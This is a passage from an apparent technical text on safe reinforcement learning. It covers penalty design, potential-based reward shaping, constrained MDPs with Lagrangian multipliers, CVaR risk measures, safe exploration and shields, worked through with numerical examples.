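Language models that are penalized for wrong answers but allowed to decline to answer can fail in a similar way. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes this collapse for policy-gradient training, which again is not Q-learning. In one simulation, the best strategy was to answer 46.9% of the questions, but the policy trained with the error penalty lost all the value of that strategy.

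A very large penalty can also destabilise learning. When most rewards are near 1, a crash penalty of −1,000 produces an update hundreds of times larger than usual. The estimated values drop sharply after each crash and then drift back up, so the greedy action keeps switching, as it did with the shortcut. Some designers prevent this by clipping all rewards to a narrow range, but clipping also makes the crash penalty smaller relative to other rewards.

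### More penalty and more harm

Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, trained an agent to choose antibiotics for patients in a simulated ward, where each prescription affected both the patient and the later spread of resistant bacteria. The agent learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-based method, so this example doesn't use Q-learning either. The reward combined treatment success, resistance, cost and side effects.

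Over 50 test episodes of 30 simulated days, the trained policy ended with an average resistant fraction of 48.24% and cured 48.18% of infected patients. Random prescribing ended with an average resistant fraction of 62.63% and cured 32.85%. Random prescribing is a weak baseline, and Liu has not validated the simulation against hospital data. Liu also trained policies with different penalties for resistance. The policy trained with the highest penalty ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the others.

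Perfect training could not produce this result if the penalty counted exactly the harm that Liu measured at the end. Let H be the harm that the penalty counts and R the rest of the reward. Let policy a be the best one at a low penalty λ, and policy b the best one at a higher penalty μ. Then

R_a − λH_a ≥ R_b − λH_b and R_b − μH_b ≥ R_a − μH_a

Adding the two inequalities gives (μ − λ)(H_a − H_b) ≥ 0, so policy b causes no more harm than policy a. Therefore, in Liu's ward, either training failed to find the best policy at the highest penalty, or the penalty was based on something other than resistance at the end of the run, such as resistance throughout the month.

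Designers can use the inequality as a simple test by training at several penalty sizes and plotting harm against penalty size. If harm clearly rises at any point as the penalty increases, the fault lies in the training or in what the penalty measures, and an even larger penalty is unlikely to fix it.

### The early exit

When a crash ends the episode, it also ends the penalties for each step, so crashing can give a higher total reward than reaching the goal. Suppose a goal worth +10 is 30 steps away, each step has a reward of −1, a crash has a reward of −10, and there is no discounting. Reaching the goal gives a total of 10 − 30 = −20, while crashing immediately gives −10.

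Reaching the goal from d steps away earns 10 − d. When d is above 20, this is less than the −10 for crashing immediately, so the optimal agent crashes if it starts more than 20 steps away and drives to the goal if it starts closer. A designer who tests it only from nearby starting points will miss this. During training, the average reward rises as episodes get shorter and the crash rate climbs. For example, an agent that goes from wandering for 100 steps to crashing immediately raises its score from about −100 to −10.

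For this starting point, the crash penalty has to exceed 20. If the agent can end up 200 steps from the goal, the crash penalty has to exceed 190. Lowering the step penalty may be easier. At 0.1 per step, the 30-step trip earns +7, so the original crash penalty is large enough.

Replacing the step cost with a bonus for staying undamaged creates the opposite problem. With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that circles forever collects a discounted total of 100, so it has no reason to finish a task worth 10. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings.

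### Moving a penalty earlier without changing the price

A designer who worries about late penalties may add an early warning, such as a small penalty for every near miss, but this can change the best policy for the worse. In the two-junction example, suppose entering junction B carries an extra penalty of 4 because a crash is possible there. The narrow road is now worth −1 − 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 4 instead of 8, so the agent switches to the detour, worth 5, even though a trained agent never crashes at B.

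Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is high for promising states and low for dangerous ones. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based reward shaping. We can apply it to the junctions by giving B a potential of −4 and A a potential of 0. Entering B then adds 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 to the reward, which warns the agent, and leaving B adds 4, which cancels that penalty after discounting. The right turn is now worth 10 + 4 = 14, and the narrow road is still worth −1 − 3.6 + 0.9 × 14 = 8.

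The refund works on any route because the terms cancel. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the episode ends at s₃ and final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent started, so it can't change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that each optimal Q-value falls by Φ(s). All the entries in a row of the table therefore shift by the same amount and keep their order.

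Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment or its rewards, no other kind of extra reward attached to individual steps is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from a standard rescaling of the reward. An ordinary near-miss penalty may leave the best policies unchanged in a given environment, but the designer would have to check. Such a penalty can also have odd side effects. For example, a robot penalised for each step it spends within a metre of a person can halve its total penalty by passing at twice the speed.

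Shaping can help the agent learn much sooner. For the car heading for a wall, the fatal action's entry did not fall until the fourth crash, and then by only 4.6. If the three doomed states between that action and the impact are given potentials of −81, −90 and −100, and the safe state before them a potential of 0, the fatal action immediately brings an extra reward of 0.9 × (−81) = −72.9. With the same step size of 0.5, its entry drops by 36.45 before the car has hit anything. The extra reward is 0 on the next two steps and +100 at the wall, where it cancels the −100 for the crash, so the agent receives the whole penalty when it could still have avoided the crash.

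The example assumes that the designer knows which states are doomed. Discounting also still applies. At γ = 0.95, a crash 50 steps ahead still counts as −7.7, although the penalty arrives sooner.

With a Q-table, a designer can get the same effect more simply by filling each row with that state's potential, Φ, and leaving the rewards alone. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the values at Φ. Every entry in a row starts at the same number, so a potential can mark junction B as dangerous but can't mark the left turn alone.

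### What shaping does not protect against

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which the agent reaches only after learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a poorly chosen potential can make learning arbitrarily slow or steer exploration away from useful states. It can also cause more accidents during learning.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this in small grid worlds, with PPO agents that could see only the squares around them. In one world, a line of lava with a single gap separated the start from the goal. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with a reward of 0, and reaching the goal earned up to 1. They compared potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal with those based on the shortest walkable path, and ran each condition with ten random seeds.

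The shortest-path potential sped up learning in the lava world. The straight-line potential gave no clear improvement over no shaping, and it more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. This happened because these potentials are negative except in final states, where they must be zero, and falling into lava is a final state. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same total to both outcomes, so dying is never the best policy, but early in training the agent responds to the larger immediate reward.

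Adding 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones removes the shaping bonus for dying, but it also lowers the reward for the last step into the goal by 1. A designer can instead add a penalty for the lava to the ordinary reward, which had no such penalty in this world. Shaping can't supply that penalty, because whatever it subtracts when the agent approaches the lava, it adds back at the end of the episode.

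Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried an ordinary bonus that rewarded every step closer to the goal but did not penalize moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. By their calculation, an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring squares can collect a discounted total of about 2 from this bonus, more than the reward for reaching the goal.

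## When to use a constraint or a risk measure instead of a penalty

To set a penalty, a designer has to say how much reward a crash is worth. Safety requirements often take a different form: a regulator may state how often a harm may happen and say nothing about an exchange rate. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer use such a limit directly. It adds a second signal to the ordinary decision problem, a cost c that counts harm separately from reward, and a budget d for that cost. The agent looks for the policy that solves

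maximise E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] subject to E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ d

A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard foundation for work on these problems. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, Altman showed that a finite problem with an attainable budget has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though the policy may have to choose actions at random.

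Discounting weakens a budget just as it weakens a penalty. If a crash costs 1 and γ is 0.95, a discounted budget of 0.01 permits a 13% probability of a crash 50 steps ahead. More generally, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost may not enforce the same limit on the long-run average. Without discounting, if a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of a crash.

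### Two routes and a budget

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns an average reward of 10 and crashes on 2% of trips, or a slow route, which earns 6 and never crashes. Crashes don't affect the reward, but a constraint limits them to 1% of trips.

The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a penalty that changes size during training. The agent keeps two tables. One holds the usual Q-values for reward, Q_r. The other holds cost values, Q_c, which predict the future cost of each action, here its crash probability. The agent takes the action with the highest

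Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)

where λ (lambda), the multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. After each batch of trips, the training program compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

The penalty weight rises while the agent is over the constraint's limit and falls while the agent is under it. The step size η (eta) sets how fast the weight changes.

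With a crash penalty of λ, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.02λ and the slow route is worth 6. The robot therefore always takes the fast route and crashes at twice the permitted rate when λ is below 200, but always takes the slow route and never crashes when λ is above 200.

The best permitted policy is to take each route on half the trips, which leads to crashes on 1% of trips and earns 8 on average. A greedy policy cannot represent this mixture, because it always takes the same action in a given state unless the table entries change. At a penalty of exactly 200, the two routes and every mixture of them have the same penalised value, so the tables cannot be used to identify the half-and-half mixture as the right one. Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, attributes the need for random policies to the lack of a Bellman optimality equation for constrained problems.

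A designer who knows the crash rates can find the mixture without a multiplier. If x is the share of trips on the fast route, the problem is to maximise 10x + 6(1 − x) subject to 0.02x ≤ 0.01, which gives x = 0.5. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the general version, a linear program whose unknowns are the discounted shares of time spent on each state-action pair. Solving it requires the transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent does not have.

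The mixture meets the 1% budget on average across the fleet, but half the trips have a 2% risk and half have none. If the regulator meant the limit to apply to every trip, the fast route is forbidden and the robot can get only a reward of 6. Any fixed penalty above 200 would have produced the same policy.

### Why the cost table cannot use the usual maximum

The targets for the reward table and the cost table have to use the same next action. Suppose an earlier junction leads to the choice between the two routes. If the reward target used the highest reward available at that choice and the cost target used the lowest cost, the agent would value the junction at 10 with no risk of a crash, a combination that neither route offers.

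*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) presents Triple-Q, a tabular algorithm that keeps one Q-table for reward and one for the constraint. It updates both as SARSA does, using the action the agent actually takes next. Its third component, a "virtual queue", serves as the multiplier. The algorithm changes the queue once per block of many episodes, which gives the tables time to adapt to each value of the multiplier. It also uses a slightly stricter constraint than the designer specified, to absorb estimation errors.

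Wei and colleagues proved that Triple-Q reaches zero constraint violation if it runs for enough episodes, but the number required is far too large to be practical. For a problem with two states, two actions and two steps per episode, their condition requires more than 10⁴⁰ episodes. They also add up violations across episodes and let episodes that are safer than necessary offset those that break the limit. Many individual episodes may therefore break the limit, even though Wei's later summary describes the result as "violation-free learning".

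### Oscillation, and safety on average

In the two-route problem, the greedy policy does not settle on either route. Let η be 1,000, let each batch contain 1,000 trips, and let λ start at 0. The fast route exceeds the budget by 0.01, so λ rises by 10 per batch and passes 200 after 20 batches. Suppose the Q-values take another 10 batches to reflect this change. By the time the robot switches to the slow route, λ has reached 300 and the robot has crashed about 600 times in 30,000 trips, twice what the budget allows.

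Now λ falls by 10 per batch. Because of the same delay, the robot returns to the fast route only when λ reaches 100. It then alternates between 20 batches on the slow route with no crashes and 20 batches on the fast route with about 400 crashes. The crash rate averages exactly 1% over a full cycle, but whenever the designer stops training, the policy either crashes at twice the budgeted rate or is slower than it needs to be.

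Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) show in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees let a safe episode cancel an unsafe one, so an algorithm can score perfectly while breaking the limit in every second episode. They point out that driving very cautiously in the next episode does not make up for having driven into a wall.

Müller and colleagues' own guarantee is based on the violations alone, so cautious episodes cannot cancel them out. To achieve it, they add a small reward for randomness to the policy's objective and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. Of these two changes, the randomness reward is the one that helps in the two-route example. With a weight of 0.5, it makes the robot take the fast route on 50% of trips when λ is 200 and on 40% when λ is 210. The policy now changes gradually with λ instead of flipping, so λ can settle at 200. They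 proved that the average violation per episode then shrinks towards zero as learning continues. Their algorithm estimates a model of the environment, so it is not Q-learning, and the proof covers only problems small enough to handle with a table.

Another response is to accept the switching and manage it. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) consider a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of the three rewards makes the right policy the only optimal one. Their method adds the multiplier to the state, trains the agent to act well for every value of the multiplier, and keeps adjusting the multiplier after training. The robot then meets its targets over the long run, although none of the policies it switches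 between would do so alone. This suits a patrol, but a car that limited its crashes this way would alternate between periods of dangerous driving and periods of careful driving.

Yu and colleagues instead store the running total of violations in the state. Their reward resembles potential-based shaping: it subtracts a penalty when the total rises above zero and gives it back when the total falls. But the potential is not reset to zero at the end, so a penalty for the final total remains. The penalty for a further violation depends on the total so far, while the reward function stays fixed. For their algorithm, which again learns a model, they proved that both the lost reward and the net violation grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. Unused budget can still offset later violations.

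Designers using neural networks have mostly tried to damp the swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the standard update responds only to the accumulated excess. They added terms for the current excess and its rate of change, which reduced the overshoot. The swings remain a problem, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller that reduces them, so far only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a network to learn a separate multiplier for each state makes the swings worse, partly because the network can penalise safe areas near hazards.

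All of these schemes become noisier when harm is rare. In a batch of 100 trips on the fast route, there is a 13% chance of no crash, and λ then falls even though the policy's crash rate is twice the budget. A budget of one crash in 10,000 trips would need tens of thousands of trips for each useful adjustment. If no policy can meet the budget, for example because every route crashes on at least 1.5% of trips, λ keeps rising until reward hardly affects the choice. The theorems don't cover this case because they assume that some policy has a crash rate strictly below the budget.

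*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concluded that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where training itself has to be safe. The later work does not overturn this for a multiplier that starts at zero, because the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget.

### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

A budget on crashes limits how often harm happens, while a risk measure also accounts for how bad the outcomes are. Suppose one action returns 10 but has a 1% chance of returning −200 instead, and another always returns 6. The risky action averages 7.9, so ordinary Q-learning selects it.

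Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the risky action, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% that return −200 and another 4% that return +10, so they average

(1 × (−200) + 4 × 10) / 5 = −32

The sure action's worst 5% average 6, so an agent that maximises this measure chooses the sure action.

The CVaR calculation treats the accident as 20 times as likely, at 20% instead of 1%. This makes the agent much more cautious but does not forbid the risky action. An agent that maximises the average accepts that action when the chance of −200 is below 1.9%, while the CVaR agent accepts it only below about 0.1%. If the accident happens once in 10,000 tries, the worst 5% of outcomes average 9.58, so the CVaR agent also takes the risk.

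To compute CVaR, the agent needs the distribution of returns, not just their average. Distributional Q-learning estimates this distribution. In the quantile regression version, published by Will Dabney and colleagues in 2017, each action has several entries, each tracking one percentile of the return. To form the targets for these entries, the agent multiplies each of the next action's entries in the next state by γ and adds the reward just received. The entry for the 5th percentile moves up by 0.05 of a small step when a target is above it and down by 0.95 of that step when a target is below it, so the movements balance when 5% of the targets are below the entry. A cautious agent then estimates each action's CVaR by averaging its lowest entries, and compares actions by that estimate.

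A table with too few entries can miss rare accidents. Here, 1% of outcomes are accidents. With 100 entries, the lowest tracks the 0.5th percentile and settles at −200, while the other 99 settle at +10. The lowest five average −32, which is the correct mean for the worst 5% of outcomes. With 32 entries, the lowest tracks the 1.6th percentile, so all 32 settle at +10 and the table doesn't reflect the accident at all. An ordinary Q-value would be 7.9, which does take the accident into account.

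### Few samples in the tail

The agent can fill the table only from outcomes it has seen, however many entries the table has. Until it first receives −200, it will estimate that the worst 5% of the risky action's outcomes average +10.

When Enwerem and colleagues simulated a robot among discs and blocks, the batches of stored safety costs contained so few extreme values that the upper percentiles coincided with the mean. They used kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed cost with a small bell curve and so gives some weight to nearby costs. This can add weight to a thin tail, but it cannot supply an accident far outside the data. Their limited tests suggested that more samples may not improve the estimate much when the distribution has a heavy tail. A simulator that stages accidents can provide the missing samples, as long as the real frequency of such accidents is known.

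Enwerem and colleagues trained a neural network with 32 percentiles per action and tested each version of the method for 100 episodes. The plain version reached 239 goals, a version whose training loss included the average safety cost reached 329, and one that used CVaR instead reached 448. The average safety cost was nearly the same for all three (0.05, 0.06 and 0.05), so the robot became much better at its task but no safer by this measure.

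The evidence that CVaR caused the improvement is also weak. The two settings tested, the worst 10% and the worst 5%, produced identical test results. The paper defines the risk term so that it depends on stored costs and not on the network's parameters, so it is unclear how the term would change what the network learns. The update also still picks the next action by its average outcome rather than its worst outcomes.

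### A plan the agent abandons halfway

An agent that maximizes CVaR can also abandon its own best plan partway through, and more data cannot fix this. Suppose the choice between the risky action and the sure 6 arises on only one trip in 20, and every other trip returns 20. At the start of the day, the worst 5% of trips are those on which the choice arises. They average 7.9 if the agent plans to take the risk and 6 if it does not, so the best plan is to take the risk. When the choice does arise, the agent considers the worst 5% of outcomes from that point, which return −32 for the risky action and 6 for the sure one, so it takes the sure action.

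Which outcomes fall in the worst 5% depends on the point in the trip from which they are measured, so the agent's preferred plan can change along the way even if it has learned nothing surprising. An agent that greedily chooses the action with the best CVaR in each state may therefore follow a policy that does not have the best CVaR for the whole trip.

One remedy is to apply the risk measure again at every step and define the goal by the result. This restores a consistent recursion, but the goal is harder to explain because the agent plans for bad luck at every step, and the effect compounds. Another is to add the missing information to the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises every trajectory that exceeds the limit. Depending on the form of the penalty,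 this is equivalent to limiting the average cost, CVaR or the worst case. Ordinary Q-learning can then handle the problem, but the table needs a row for every combination of state and accumulated cost.

The right remedy depends on whose risk the designer has in mind. An operator responsible for a year's accidents may want the plan made at the start, while a passenger in the car when the choice arises has good reason to prefer the second calculation.

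### Cost values in a 2026 benchmark

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses cost values without a multiplier that has to converge. The system learns from recorded episodes, which requires additional safeguards. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to imitate the recorded actions. Two pairs of networks estimate reward values and cost values, and the training loss steers the transformer towards high reward and low cost. In use, the transformer generates several candidate actions. The system discards those whose cost value exceeds the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest reward value among the rest. An operator can change the budget without retraining.

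Hu and colleagues tested the system on 38 simulated robot control and driving tasks, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Its average cost was under the limit on all 38 tasks. The average cost of BCQ-Lag, a Q-learning method with a Lagrange multiplier, was under the limit on 15.

A network trained only to imitate the recorded episodes that had stayed within the limit was also under the limit on 37 of the 38 tasks. The new system's advantage over this network was mostly in reward, and mostly in driving, where it scored 0.71 on a normalised scale compared with 0.36 for the imitator. On the two groups of robot tasks, the new system scored 0.42 and 0.62, compared with 0.36 and 0.58 for the imitator.

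The perfect record also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because for each task Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that had passed the cost test in evaluation. Several results are just under the limit, at 0.98 or 0.99 of it, and these are averages over episodes, so single episodes may have gone well over. Their experiments with parts of the method removed do support using the cost values. On one driving task, adding the cost term alone cut the cost from 0.94 of the limit to 0.14 with no loss of reward. On a hopping robot, it cut the cost from 0.65 to 0.22, but the reward fell from 0.54 to 0.15.

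### When nobody can write the constraint down

A constraint requires somebody to define a cost function, but experts often act safely without being able to list the rules they follow. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer those rules from demonstrations. If an experienced driver always takes the slow route and forgoes 4 units of reward each time, something must be wrong with the fast route. But the demonstrations do not show whether the problem is a crash risk, a weight limit or a school. Many sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour, so these methods usually look for the smallest set that does.

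*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations without trying to recover the rules. It trains a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to be among those the experts visited. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones, with larger penalties for less familiar states. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from assigning higher Q-values in unfamiliar states than those of a matched demonstration, so that it does not value an untried shortcut above what the expert did.

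They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks. The table compares SafeQIL with the human demonstrators and with soft actor-critic, the unconstrained method that SafeQIL builds on.

| Task | Human reward / cost | Unconstrained reward / cost | SafeQIL reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
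| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 92%, but never came near the human demonstrators' cost of zero. On three tasks its reward was also lower than theirs, and on two of those it was negative. A rival method that infers an explicit constraint did better than SafeQIL on the circling task, with a cost of 5.5 and a similar reward. On the first task, however, its cost was 63.0, which was worse than using no constraint. On this evidence, demonstrations can make an agent less harmful than one that ignores safety, but they do not replace a stated limit.

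SafeQIL's use of familiarity also makes the system harder to approve. An unfamiliar state may be safe, and the method provides no rule for an inspector to check.

### Choosing between them

A penalty is the natural choice when someone can justify a numerical trade-off between the harm and the reward. For example, operators already pay for tyre wear, late deliveries and minor scrapes. With such a penalty, ordinary Q-learning needs only one Q-table, and its convergence theorem still holds.

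A constraint fits when the requirement is a permitted rate of harm and nobody can justify a particular penalty size. It also counts harm separately from reward, so an unsafe policy is visible even when its reward is high. The harm has to be frequent enough to measure, and the early violations have to happen somewhere harmless, usually in a simulator. Before deployment, the designer should freeze the policy and measure its rate of harm on new episodes, because the training average covers a sequence of policies rather than the final one. If the finished system must follow a fixed rule, the Lagrange multiplier used to enforce the constraint amounts to an automatic search for a penalty. That search can still be worthwhile, because Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found results to be highly sensitive to the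 multiplier's value.

A risk measure is most useful when outcomes vary widely in severity and the bad ones are not too rare, as with a drug dose that usually helps but sometimes causes a serious reaction. The share of outcomes it averages should be small enough for the harm to dominate the average but large enough to include many recorded cases. For a one-in-10,000 injury, meeting both conditions requires an enormous dataset. A designer can also combine a constraint with a risk measure by setting a limit on the CVaR of the cost.

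Penalties, constraints and risk measures are all unsuitable for a harm that must not happen even once. Each weighs the harm against something or averages it over many trips, and with all three the agent learns about the harm from examples. To prevent such a harm, the designer has to keep the agent from taking the dangerous action at all.

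## Exploring when a mistake is costly

An agent that always takes the greedy action can miss better ones. In the two-junction example, if every entry starts at zero and the agent takes the detour first, that entry rises to 2.5. The agent then takes the detour on every trip and never learns that the narrow road is worth 8. To find such improvements, it has to sometimes take actions that currently look worse. The exploration-exploitation problem is how to divide actions between trying other options (exploration) and using the best known one (exploitation).

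Even a low exploration rate can cause frequent fatal failures. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and one of the four actions available at each step is fatal. The agent has learned a perfect greedy policy but still chooses a random action 10% of the time (ε = 0.1). A quarter of its random actions are fatal, so each step carries a risk of 0.1 × 1/4 = 2.5%. The chance of surviving all 20 steps is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of episodes end fatally. If the task takes 200 steps, more than 99% do.

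To reduce the risk of disaster to one episode in 1,000, the designer has to cut epsilon to 0.0002. The agent then needs about 20,000 episodes, on average, to try a particular untested action once in a particular state, and about 20 of those episodes end in disaster. As with the sample bounds for Q-learning, exploring less often only spreads the harm over a longer time.

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) measured how often a Q-learning agent fell off the cliff in the cliff-walking grid. With epsilon at 0.1, it fell an average of 2.2 times per episode over 100,000 episodes. The average episode took 181 steps, although the shortest path takes 13, so the fall rate probably describes an agent still searching for a route more than a trained one.

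### Optimism leads the agent to untested dangers

Epsilon-greedy exploration is also wasteful, because the agent keeps trying actions it has already found to be bad. More efficient methods rely on optimism, which means the agent treats an action as good until the evidence shows otherwise.

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to start every table entry too high. Suppose all entries in the two-junction example start at 20, which is more than any trip can earn. If the agent turns right on its first visit to junction B, it earns 10 and the entry for that turn drops to 15. The entry for turning left is still 20, so on the next visit the agent turns left and crashes. If the entries had started at zero and the agent had turned right first, it would never have turned left by choice.

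Confidence-bound methods work in a similar way. They add a bonus to each Q-value, such as 20/√n for an action tried n times, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. The bonus falls from 10 after four tries to 2 after 100, so the agent stops choosing an action once the evidence against it is strong enough. An untried action gets the largest bonus, even if it leads off a cliff.

If somebody can reset the world after each disaster, optimism is much better than random exploration. In the 20-step task, an optimistic agent with a large enough penalty needs only one disaster at each step, 20 in all, to learn which actions are fatal. The epsilon-greedy agent has about 20 disasters in its first 50 episodes and keeps having them at the same rate. But if the first disaster is final, optimism is a poor choice because it sends the agent towards the danger early.

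Sorstkins and colleagues found a related effect. Their agent also estimated, for each action, how likely it was to get back to its previous state within a few steps. On the cliff, the agent did best when these estimates started at or near zero, so that it assumed moves were irreversible. Starting values of 0.5 or more led to frequent falls. In a taxi task where most moves are reversible, high starting values worked better. Choosing the right starting value therefore required knowing in advance how dangerous the task was.

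### Why a regret bound does not limit harm

Theorists usually judge exploration by regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Under a typical guarantee, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Such a guarantee can permit a lot of harm. If the bound is √T after T steps and each crash adds 100 to the regret, it permits 10 crashes in the first million steps and 100 in the first 100 million. The permitted number of crashes keeps growing, even though the permitted rate falls. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours.

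*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a stricter measure. It scores each action by its probability of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the scores. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and its mistakes add a total risk of √10,000 = 100, or an average of 1% per step. It then has practically no chance of surviving. If the total is 1, it has a 37% chance, and for a 99% chance it has to keep the total near 0.01. This total is the agent's regret, and it must therefore shrink towards zero for longer runs, whereas the usual guarantees let it grow.

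### Safety requires knowledge from outside

An agent that learns only from its own experience cannot be sure of both avoiding fatal actions and finding large rewards. Two worlds can be identical in everything the agent has seen so far, yet an untried left turn leads to a large reward in one and destroys the agent in the other. Because the agent has the same data in both worlds, it has the same probability of turning left in both. If it ever tries the turn, it is destroyed in one world, and if it never does, it misses the reward in the other. To tell the worlds apart before turning, it needs information from outside its own experience.

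Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, likewise argue that an agent learning without a model avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, also hold that exploration can avoid all undesirable states only with external knowledge. The practical methods differ in the kind of knowledge they need.

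| Method | Knowledge from outside | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | A model of everything the environment might do | No violations while the environment behaves as modelled |
| Barrier or Lyapunov function | Equations for how actions change the state | The system stays in the safe set if the equations are right |
| Learned safety critic | Recorded failures | Usually nothing, though tests show fewer failures |
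| Human blocking | A person who recognises danger in time | Only as much as the person can |
| Simulator | A copy of the environment | No real harm during training |
| Safe-Support Q-Learning | A policy that already stays in the safe set | No harm during data collection, if the policy really is safe |

An agent can also ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, such an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, they gave an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero over long runs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* builds on the rule that the agent acts alone when a state is close to one it has asked about before, and asks otherwise. This rule depends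 on a good measure of closeness. If two patients have similar recorded measurements but one has a dangerous allergy, an agent that has asked only about the other patient may treat the allergic one without asking.

### Shields: blocking actions with a formal model

A shield is a program that checks each action before it reaches the environment and allows only those that cannot lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues build one from a set of safety rules and a coarse model of what the environment might do after each action. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "the tank must never overflow".

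Alshiekh and colleagues treat these descriptions as a game between the controller and an environment that always makes the worst move the model allows. They compute the safe set, which contains every state from which the controller can follow the rules forever under the model. The shield then permits an action only if every possible result is in the safe set.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the controller must leave the valve in each new position for at least three seconds. In the worst case, opening it adds 6 litres before the controller can close it again. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100, which is not allowed, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A learning agent can find the most energy-efficient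 schedule within these limits without ever overflowing the tank.

Q-learning's convergence theorem still applies under a shield, but only to the permitted actions, so the agent learns the best policy the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues combined shields with tabular Q-learning and epsilon-greedy exploration in two grid worlds. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. The researchers also trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that outputs Q-values in place of a table, to drive a simulated car around a block. The car never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one.

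The grid-world shields used exact models, which are rarely available for real environments. If the pipe in the water-tank example delivered 2.5 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 7.5 litres and overflow the tank. The shield's calculation does not cover this case. It counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. A designer can allow for faster inflows by making the shield more restrictive. To cover inflows of up to 10 litres per second, it would have to forbid opening the valve above 69 litres.

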